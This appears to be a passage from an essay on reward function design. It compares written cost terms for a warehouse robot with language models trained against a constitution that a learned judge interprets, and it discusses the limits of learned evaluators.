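Language-model developers also write down what they want. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that the training signal can come from a specification, or from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, but that another language model interprets the document. Measurement against the written standard therefore relies on a trained judge. The warehouse designers, by contrast, can apply the wet-floor term to any recorded state and get the same number every time, as long as the record shows the water.

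*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends keeping the world model, which predicts what will happen, separate from the planner, which chooses what to do. Merging them makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search. A language model's knowledge and dispositions share the same weights, so researchers can't replace one without affecting the other.

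This advantage shrinks as the cost function relies more on learned parts. If a trained network rates whether somebody is in pain, the agent also depends on a learned evaluation, and the designers' remaining advantage is mostly that they know which component produces it. Sub-goal critics and critics inferred from experts have no written cost to check against. The maze experiment shows that even a collision term can stop tracking real collisions when the encoder leaves out an obstacle.

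Language models also have an advantage over a short list of cost terms, because they learn from text about what people value. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that much human morality comes from culture, and that Claude models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations using intuitions from text and later training. Byrnes himself expects reinforcement-learning agents to be much harder to align than today's language models. A language model asked to move boxes has been trained on plenty of text about how people view crushed goods, but the warehouse robot will keep crushing them until someone adds a fourth cost term for damage.
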